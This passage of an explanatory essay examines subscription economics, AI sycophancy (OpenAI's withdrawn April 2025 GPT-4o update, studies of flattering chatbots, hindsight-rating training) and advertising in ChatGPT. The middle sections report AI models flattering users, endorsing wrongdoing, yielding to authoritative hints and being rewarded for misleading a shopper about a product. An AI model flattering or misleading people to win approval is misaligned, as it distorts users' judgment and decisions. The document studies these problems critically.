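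The newspaper didn't clearly gain or lose money from automatic renewal. Revenue was about 2.5 cents higher per reader offered a trial, on an average of about 29 cents, but after 16 months the difference was no longer statistically significant. A company could easily think it was gaining much more, because automatic renewal looked 13 times as effective among people who took a trial and stayed on. Even a proper experiment would have misled the newspaper if it had stopped after six months, when readers offered automatic renewal had still been subscribed for more days in total. They fell behind only after about a year. Social media companies make a similar mistake when they judge a change to the feed after two weeks.

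### Making people decide again

Governments have mostly tried to make cancelling easier. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have made leaving a subscription as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck it down before it took effect, as Bode recounts in *click to cancel*. New York City announced its own rules in July 2026, and other cities and states are passing similar laws, according to Williams's *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (2026).

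Britain plans to go further. People there spend £1.6bn a year on subscriptions they don't want, according to TechRadar (*We spend £1.6bn a year on subscriptions we don’t want*). The government has brought its new rules forward by three months, to January 2027 (O'Sullivan (2026), in *Andy Burnham’s Subscription Trap Ban*). Companies will have to send reminders before renewal payments and before the first payment after a trial, and let people who joined online leave online. Customers will also be able to change their minds within 14 days of joining and after certain renewals (Subscription Compass, *Click-to-cancel readiness check*).

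The UK subscription rules were still awaiting Parliament's approval in early December 2026. They would cover only contracts made from 1 January 2027, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*, so they would not apply to subscriptions that people have already forgotten. Under the draft rules, customers can lose the first 14-day right to cancel digital content once they agree to start using it (Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps*).

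The European Union has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal button since June 2026. Buyers can use it during the period when they may change their minds about a purchase, usually 14 days, so it won't help someone who forgets a subscription for a year.

Easy cancellation helps only people who remember that they are paying. To help the others, a company has to remind them or stop charging them until they renew. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose every six months whether to renew would remove 45 per cent of the extra revenue from inattention. Asking every month would remove all of it, but people who like a service would find that tiresome, and some would lose it by accident.

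Companies could also refund months in which a customer didn't use the service. This would protect customers more broadly than the British rules, which require refunds of overpayments when a contract ends. Refunds for unused months would help people who ignore reminders, but the rule would have to define use. If one visit counted, companies could go back to chasing engagement, for example by sending a notification on the last day of the month to get a tap. The definition would also fail for services such as home security, which people pay for but hope never to need. It may be better to require active renewal only from customers whose accounts have been dormant for some time, as Einav and colleagues suggest for digital services.

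Most of the gym members would have saved money by paying per use, and a ten-visit pass doesn't need to be cancelled. But a charge for each visit might have discouraged some of them from going, and for tempting services it brings back the film renter's problem of spending more than she planned.

### How much better than a click

Signing up for a subscription is better evidence of a considered preference than a click is. People have to enter their card details, and the newspaper's readers were thinking months ahead when they did. Later payments are much weaker evidence. If a subscriber has an 18 per cent chance of reconsidering each month, she decides about twice a year whether to keep paying, and the company collects the other ten payments without a decision. Companies can better measure how many subscribers still want the service by the share who enter new details when a card expires than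 by the share who pay each month.

The form of the fee also affects which customers a company wants. Suppose an AI assistant costs its maker 2 cents a request. At a flat $20 a month, the company makes a profit of $18 on a subscriber who sends 100 requests and no profit on one who sends 1,000. The most profitable subscriber is one who has forgotten her account, at least until she notices the charge. If the company charged 4 cents a request instead, it would make $2 on the light user and $20 on the heavy one, so it would gain from answers that led to more questions. Under either plan, the company earns as much from a request that wastes a customer's time as from one that helps her, unless she notices and leaves.

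## GPT-4o and training on users' approval

A customer may cancel an AI assistant if she notices it wasting her time, but she is less likely to notice if it flatters her. In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained that version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

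### How a thumbs-up changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT's models. A model first learns from examples of ideal replies. It then goes through *reinforcement learning*:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes replies.
2. The training system scores the replies on several measures, known as reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.
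3. The system adjusts the model so that it writes high-scoring replies more often.

People can't rate every reply a model produces in training, so companies often train a *preference model* on a sample of human ratings and use its predictions as a reward (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Social media platforms similarly use a few survey answers to predict how users would answer about every post.

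The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a man asks whether to leave his job to sell a weak invention. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the company's main measure and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering reply scores higher overall if approval gets more than a fifth of the total weight.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

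A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply before acting on it. It is also easy to game, even unintentionally. Publishers on social media work out what a ranking algorithm favours and supply it, whereas training on thumbs-ups does this automatically, because it reinforces whatever earns approval.

### The April update

OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. Faced with the testers' doubts and the users' approval, OpenAI released the update.

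The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. It therefore largely tested whether users approved of a model trained on their approval.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

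OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. It also said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

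*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI defends the data on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good reason to have someone review the reply, but a weaker reason to use the rating directly as a reward, since people may also give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they didn't want to hear.

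### What flattery does to people

Other models also side with their users, though usually less blatantly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and report that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The figure combines three sets of material:

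- On general requests for advice, the models' rate of endorsement was 48 per cent higher than people's, which was 39 per cent.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. Reddit users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong.
- On descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47 per cent.

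These three figures average 49, so the headline number is almost certainly in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of what people described when asking for general advice.

One Reddit user had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park, according to The Decoder.

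Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those given a flattering chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right than the others and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

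People also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it. Neither a colder tone nor telling people that the adviser was an AI reduced the effect of flattery on their judgment.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives without taking a side. The paper finds that flattering AI also changes how people feel about dealing with one another.

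In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline. Meng pointed out that people also flatter each other, so strangers' verdicts on Reddit may be harsher than the advice people usually get. Meng also warned that less flattering systems might seem less empathetic and be harder to use (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

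Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute, and found similar results when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They conceded they didn't know how the models would compare with close friends.

Meng is probably right that friends would have been kinder, but people know their friends are on their side. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment those who thought the adviser more objective were more influenced by its flattery. Someone who thinks a chatbot is neutral can't discount its praise as she would a friend's.

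### Approval now and regret later

These experiments measured people's opinions immediately after they read the advice. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of later effects in real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They focused on conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. An AI classifier checked 1.5 million conversations and found severe risks of these kinds at rates from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 1,300.

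The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when the text showed signs that a user had actually adopted a judgment or taken an action that wasn't their own. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

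The contrast is weaker than it looks. The classifier often recognised such cases because the user expressed regret, and such users will naturally give low ratings. The high and low ratings also came from different people, so nobody has shown the same users changing their minds.

The exception, which may matter more, is that users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave better ratings than average. Asking them again later might not help, because they would judge the advice by the beliefs they got from it.

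Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would correct for this. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment, had Claude write up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose the best. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgment. The preference model was therefore a better guide than raw thumbs ratings, which favoured such conversations, but it did little to discourage them.

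Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect some users' sincere and lasting wish to hand over decisions, and they don't regard such deference as harmful in itself. But a thumbs-up from a user who let Claude write to her boyfriend doesn't show whether she will later endorse that choice or regret it.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks, long enough to see their opinions change. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied how much it tried to form a relationship by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves,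 while the colder ones were formal.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder ones more so. They found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

People who used the friendlier versions nevertheless became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, each by about 6 points. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with the colder versions. Across all the versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a friendlier version instead of a colder one would add one person to this group.

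A company that judged these chatbots by the first conversation would have picked a friendly version and overestimated how much people would like it a month later. But people's ratings never reversed, so the first impression exaggerated a real preference. Using the chatbot may also change the preference. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which includes a 28-day trial with 981 people, reports that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose to receive it. If so, later ratings are better informed but come from people the product has already influenced.

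### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

The most developed remedy is to delay the rating until the result is known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, do this with simulated results, since waiting for real ones would be slow and could expose people to harm. In their main example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and can learn what each model offers only by asking a chatbot:

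1. A simulated customer questions the chatbot, then buys one of three televisions or none.
2. A second AI model, the *world model*, works out what happens next, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. An evaluator sees the outcomes of two such conversations and picks the better one.
4. The training system uses these choices to adjust the chatbot.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. None of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that one does and she is 90 per cent sure it's right, she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. An immediate rating therefore rewards the lie. If she rates the chatbot after learning that the television lacks 8K resolution, the lie scores −1 and the truth would score 0.

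The world model may be wrong about the outcome, but the chatbot can't improve its score by misleading the customer, because what it tells her doesn't affect the world model's predictions.

Liang and colleagues trained one small model with immediate ratings and another with hindsight ratings, then had 200 people shop with one or the other. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether what they had bought met their requirements:

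| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first row would have shown almost no difference between the two models. In the last row, the model trained on immediate ratings led to nearly three times as much regret as the other.

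Shopping is an easy case, however, because the television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. If the same method were used on a quarrel between sisters, the world model would have to predict how an apology would go. If it wrongly predicted that apologies usually fail, the chatbot would learn to discourage them. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, hindsight training improved the original model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667. An AI model also supplied the ratings used in training, so people judged only the finished chatbots.

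The method remains a research proposal, and OpenAI's two accounts of the April update don't mention anything like it.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes using the user's next message as a source of hindsight that is easier to collect. If someone asks for a yes or no and gets a paragraph, she may reply, "I said YES or NO only." The model then recalculates how likely each word of its answer is given her complaint, and training discourages the words that became less likely. This works well when the model failed to follow an instruction. It could make sycophancy worse when the user objects to a correct answer, since the model might learn to give in. It also misses mistakes the user hasn't noticed yet, as when a customer is satisfied until the wrong television arrives. This method, too, is published research that no company has said it uses.

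### Asking later, or counting who returns

Companies could instead ask real users what they think some time after a conversation. YouTube has asked people about videos they watched in the past week. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but doesn't explain in its accounts how it would measure this. *Position* (2026) argues that AI companies rarely measure long-term outcomes, partly because these are hard to turn into the frequent rewards that training needs.

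A survey could be useful without supplying all those rewards. If OpenAI had asked one in 10,000 of its 500 million weekly users whether they were still glad of advice from a week earlier, and one in ten had answered, it would have had 5,000 answers. That is twice the number of people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and probably enough to detect a large difference between two versions before launch. The survey still wouldn't identify people who had come to believe something false and were grateful for it.

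OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". OpenAI also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes the company as also saying that people should not use ChatGPT when it isn't helpful.

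Rejecting time spent as a goal is an improvement because it removes the reason to prolong a conversation. Whether users did what they came for is a better measure, but it is hard to observe. The measure can also reward a chatbot for simply agreeing with users. If a woman wants to hear that she was right in an argument with her sister, she gets what she came for as soon as the chatbot agrees.

Return visits are easier to count, and they are the measure OpenAI reports to the public. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says the company's daily and weekly user numbers keep reaching record highs. But Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them, and Kirk and colleagues' participants wanted more AI companionship even as the friendlier chatbots' appeal faded. Return visits are less misleading for factual questions,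 where people are more likely to discover that an answer was wrong. For personal advice, a company that trained its models to bring people back could end up with much the same model as one that trained on thumbs-up ratings.

### Whether newer models flatter less

Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but hasn't disappeared. Outside tests show that it still varies a lot with the situation. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek diagnostic cases with misleading hints. Rates of sycophancy ranged from 12.5 per cent, for Grok with an ordinary hint, to 54 per cent, for Gemini when the hint appeared to come from an authority. Across the models, the odds of sycophancy were nearly three times as high with a hint that seemed to come from an authority as with an ordinary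 one.

These rates probably overstate how often flattery turns a correct answer into a wrong one, because the models generally followed the hint more often on cases they had got wrong without it. The test covers a single medical specialty, and it measures deference about facts, which may have little to do with whether a model takes someone's side in a quarrel.

Meanwhile, models have become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the level that participants found most appealing. This friendliness may make sycophancy harder to remove, since *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* finds that warmth and sycophancy can go together. In its tests, researchers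 added a user's wrong belief to a question and checked whether the model changed a correct answer to match.

### Would a less flattering model lose customers?

Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will fix flattery, because users prefer the models that mislead them. *When the market asks no price* similarly argues that flattery survives because it keeps people coming back. But OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model after four days, partly because of user feedback, and Kirk and colleagues' participants liked the friendliest version less than a moderately friendly one. Competition therefore seems to discourage flattery that people notice. It may still reward subtler flattery, such as that of the "soft-sycophantic" assistant tested in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which starts by agreeing, raises objections gently and treats pushback as a strong reason to change its answer.

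Some people feel strongly about losing a model they like, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users protested that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. The restored model was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn that April. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, and said only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day.

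That figure understates the model's appeal, because most ChatGPT users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could disappoint GPT-4o's admirers without losing many customers. The protests are hard to interpret. Some protesters had presumably thought about what the model gave them and wanted to keep it, but Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that others would have felt the loss keenly even if they were enjoying the conversations less.

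A less flattering model is at its greatest disadvantage when people compare two replies side by side or try a chatbot only once. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a month of use removed most of that disadvantage, so a company selling a less flattering assistant would do better to offer a long trial than a quick demonstration. It might also do better selling to employers than to individuals, because an employer can judge her staff's work without having been flattered by the assistant.

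## Advertising in ChatGPT

Most people use ChatGPT without a paid subscription, and since February 2026 advertisers have helped pay for their answers. Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October 2024 that he found advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort for us as a business model".

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Logged-in adults saw ads on the free plan and on Go, which Fortune (2026) reported cost $8 a month. Subscribers to the more expensive plans saw none. Free users could turn ads off by accepting fewer messages a day.

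OpenAI promised that it would always keep ChatGPT's answers independent of ads, keep conversations private, and leave users in control of their experience. It also kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from subjects such as health and politics, but promised this only for the test. It said it would always offer a plan without ads, but did not rule out ads on other paid plans (*ChatGPT Shows Ads*).

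### A few dollars per user

In March, OpenAI said its advertising was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. By 31 August the rate was $1 billion, and tens of thousands of advertisers were using the service (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). These figures extrapolate recent revenue to a full year, so a few days of heavy shopping may account for much of the $3 billion.

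OpenAI's goals for ad revenue were much higher, at $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). It will probably miss the 2026 goal. Even if it had earned at the August rate from launch through the end of August, at $2 billion a year from September through November, and at $3 billion a year in December, its total for 2026 would be only about $1.3 billion.

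OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October. Annual ad revenue of $3 billion would be $2.50 per user, while a Go subscriber at $8 a month pays $96 a year. The average for people who see ads must be higher than $2.50, because the 1.2 billion include subscribers who don't. To earn $100 billion from the same number of users, OpenAI would need about $83 from each. It could raise its prices, find more users, or show more ads. In July it tested placements that hold several advertisers at once (MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*), and it has since signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused space, according to The Information. Its restraint in the first year is therefore not a reliable indication of what users will see in 2030.

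### How ChatGPT picks an ad

The software that chooses ads runs separately from the software that writes answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and looks for ads that might match.
2. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates.
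3. Filters check whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to attract engagement. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertisers' budgets.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the answer.

In *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, OpenAI describes its ad sales as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests that advertisers paying by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. The page doesn't give the formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score and charge the winner just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a user asks for recipes. A meal-kit company bids $4 a click and has a relevance of 0.5, while a grocer bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.9. The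 grocer wins by 2.7 to 2 and pays 2/0.9, or about $2.22, for each click. A more useful ad can therefore beat a higher bid, provided that relevance measures usefulness. If relevance mainly measures how likely people are to click, the auction has the same weakness as a feed ranked by clicks.

In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), OpenAI defended charging by the click by arguing that people often use ChatGPT to make decisions, so a click can show that an ad helped. That is more plausible for someone comparing mattresses than for someone scrolling through a feed. By August, most campaigns were charged by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. A purchase is better evidence than a click, but the seller records it before the buyer knows whether the product suits her. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, naive users' mistaken purchases would all count as successes by this measure.

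Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said in June that the company wanted people to judge its ads by whether they help users get things done (AdExchanger). But advertisers still pay for views, clicks and sales. The early results OpenAI has publicised are also about benefits to advertisers. WeightWatchers, for example, paid 15.3 per cent less for each new customer it attributed to ChatGPT than it typically paid through search ads (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). Some of those customers might have joined anyway. OpenAI is working with measurement companies on experiments that compare different areas, which should show whether the ads cause sales. OpenAI would have to ask buyers some weeks later to find out whether they are glad of their purchases.

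Advertisers can try to game the matching by supplying "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which they want to appear. A payday lender could describe conversations about running out of money. The hints don't guarantee a placement, and advertisers can't see the search queries that the ad system generates. OpenAI also doesn't plan to show them which prompts their ads appeared beside (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). Withholding this information protects users' privacy and makes it harder to target people in trouble, but it also means OpenAI is the only company that can check where the ads appeared.

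### When an ad is worth showing

Every ad carries some risk of driving a user away. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, for each question from a non-paying user, whether to include an ad. An ad earns money immediately. An answer without one earns nothing, but it improves the user's experience, so she is more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Either answer costs the same to produce, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. In simplified form, the company should show an ad when:

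ad revenue > (added chance that she leaves × value of keeping her) + (lost chance that she subscribes × value of a subscription)

Suppose that keeping a free user is worth $10 in future advertising and that each ad raises her chance of leaving by 1 in 1,000. Each ad then costs the company an expected 1 cent. If an ad-free answer would have raised her chance of subscribing by 1 in 10,000, and a subscription is worth $200, the company loses another 2 cents. It should then show any ad that earns more than 3 cents.

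Competition raises the bar. If she could easily switch to another chatbot, each ad might make her 3 in 1,000 more likely to leave, and the ad would have to earn more than 5 cents. The table applies both thresholds to three questions, again with invented numbers:

| Question | Chance of a click | Price of a click | Ad revenue | Show an ad without rivals? | Show an ad with rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
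| How does photosynthesis work? | 0.1% | $1 | 0.1 cents | No | No |
| Which running shoes should I buy? | 1% | $4 | 4 cents | Yes | No |
| Which mortgage should I take? | 1% | $20 | 20 cents | Yes | Yes |

Competition removes ads for cheap purchases such as shoes but not for expensive ones such as mortgages, because advertisers pay most to influence expensive decisions. Ads are therefore hardest to remove from the questions where bad advice would cost users most.

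Zhang and colleagues also account for people subscribing to escape the ads. If each ad raised the chance of someone doing so by 1 in 10,000, the extra subscriptions would offset the 2 cents of lost ones, and without rivals the threshold would fall to 1 cent. A company can therefore profit from making its free plan mildly annoying.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, companies that show many ads earn more at first but end up with fewer users and slower subscription growth. Switching to ad-free answers later doesn't recover what they would have gained by offering them from the start. These results depend on assumptions about how users behave. In particular, the simulations assume that users who leave never return, which makes driving them away look especially costly. A company that needs money soon may care less about the long run. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a report that OpenAI expects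 $115 billion of capital spending by 2029.

The rule restrains a company only where an ad makes people leave. A user may go elsewhere if an ad interrupts her, but she would probably never find out if an ad led a chatbot to recommend a slightly worse mortgage, so the company would lose nothing.

### What other companies have chosen

Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic as "strictly ad-free", and the company promoted this in a Super Bowl commercial attacking ads in AI. This gives people who dislike ads an alternative, and that kind of competition raises the threshold in the model. Anthropic also has no advertiser to please when someone asks which mortgage to take. It still has the usual incentives of a subscription business, such as profiting from customers who forget to cancel.

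Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, two days before OpenAI announced its own. But Google was already showing ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that Google chooses those ads using both the user's query and the AI's answer, and that Microsoft uses signals from conversations to make ads in its Copilot assistant more relevant.

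Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps. Someone who asks Meta's assistant about hiking boots may later see an ad for them on Instagram. The ad doesn't clutter the chat, and she may never connect it with her question. In terms of Zhang and colleagues' rule, Meta earns money from the conversation with little risk of driving her away from the chatbot. Counting only the ads inside chats therefore underestimates how much advertisers pay for what people tell an AI.

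### Who gains when ads pay for the free plan

OpenAI argues that ads let it offer more people a better free service. Ji and colleagues test this argument in a model of a single company that sells several plans. The company chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each plan, but it can't tell how much any particular customer values quality.

That creates a problem even without ads. If the company improves its cheapest plan, customers on expensive plans may switch down unless it cuts their prices. Suppose people's valuations of quality are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selling a little more quality to someone with a valuation of *θ* brings in *θ*, but the company then has to give a discount to everyone with a higher valuation, who make up a share 1 − *θ* of the population. Its net gain is:

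*θ* − (1 − *θ*) = 2*θ* − 1

This is negative whenever *θ* is below one half. A company funded only by subscriptions therefore gives half of the population no useful service, even if serving them would cost almost nothing. Suppose each unit of quality also brings in 0.2 of advertising revenue. If we ignore the nuisance of the ads, the cut-off falls to 0.4, and another tenth of the population gets a useful service.

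Ads on cheaper plans can hurt people who pay to avoid them. Suppose a customer values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and a middle plan at $18. If the middle plan costs $8, it would leave her $10 better off, so the company can charge her at most $20 for the ad-free plan. If ads lower the middle plan's value to $13, it would leave her only $5 better off, and the company can charge $25 for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that some people on the plans with the most ads are better off than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions, while people on plans with fewer ads or none are worse off.

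This supports OpenAI's argument only in part. ChatGPT had a free plan before it had ads, so free users would have had some service without them. They gain if the ads paid for a better service or prevented cuts to the free plan; otherwise they just get ads. The model also assumes the seller has no competitors, but if OpenAI raised the price of its ad-free plans, some subscribers could move to Claude.

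Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers than either a ban or no limit. A simple example shows why. Suppose that ads fund all of a free service, so its quality is proportional to the number of ads, *a*, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose also that ads spoil a share *a* of that quality. The user then gets *a*(1 − *a*). This is zero if the government bans ads, because there is no service, and zero at the maximum, because the ads ruin it. It is highest when *a* is one half. In the full model, a limit also helps people who see no ads, because it makes the middle plan better and the company has to offer them a better deal to keep them from switching down to it.

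A regulator would find the right limit hard to set because it depends on how much ads spoil the service and how much of the revenue goes into improving it. The limit would also need revising as computing gets cheaper. In the model, lower costs lead the company to offer better service and show fewer ads to many users. Its advertising revenue can still rise because better service makes the remaining ads more valuable.

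### Whether the ads put people off

In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them. In August, it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It gave no figures either time and didn't explain how it measured trust. Few people use the controls on social media feeds, so a low dismissal rate may show only that ignoring an ad is less trouble than removing it. OpenAI could have learned more from the number of free users who accepted fewer messages to avoid ads, but it didn't publish that number.

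The growth in ChatGPT's audience doesn't show whether ads are driving users away. Weekly users rose from more than 1 billion in August to 1.2 billion in October while ads were spreading to new countries, but they might have risen faster without ads. To find out, OpenAI would need a holdout group like Facebook's. ChatGPT's users may mind ads more than Facebook's do, because they often come for advice, and an ad beneath advice can make people question it.

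*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,063 people in total, on how people react to ads in AI services. When one ad-supported plan was added to a choice between a limited free plan and an expensive subscription, some free users moved up to it and some paying subscribers moved down to it. When there were two ad-supported plans, free users still moved up but subscribers mostly stayed where they were, perhaps because comparing the options was too much trouble. OpenAI's line-up, with ads on both the free plan and Go, resembles the second arrangement.

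Whether the ads were text, images or video made no difference to people's engagement with their searches, but longer ads led to more engagement than shorter ones. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla suggest that very short ads briefly irritate people and offer nothing in return. Companies should be cautious about acting on this surprising result, because the experiments measured immediate reactions to a task, and Kirk and colleagues found that such reactions can change with longer use.

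Other research suggests that ads reduce trust or openness. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which an AI disclosed that a product the user had asked for was an advertisement. People trusted the AI less because it seemed less neutral. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, in which 27 per cent said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Someone who withholds details of her finances gets worse financial advice, so ads could make answers less useful even if they did not influence how the chatbot writes them.

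If labeling ads reduces trust, as the result on disclosure suggests, a company that labels its ads will look less neutral than one that hides them, at least until someone exposes the hidden ads. Requiring every chatbot to label ads would remove that disadvantage, but users would still not know whether their lower trust was justified.

### Whether the ads change the answers

None of these findings shows that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says ads don't influence them, and this is believable for any individual reply because separate systems handle the ads and the answers. The ad system receives information from the conversation, but the model doesn't need information about which companies are bidding to write its answer.

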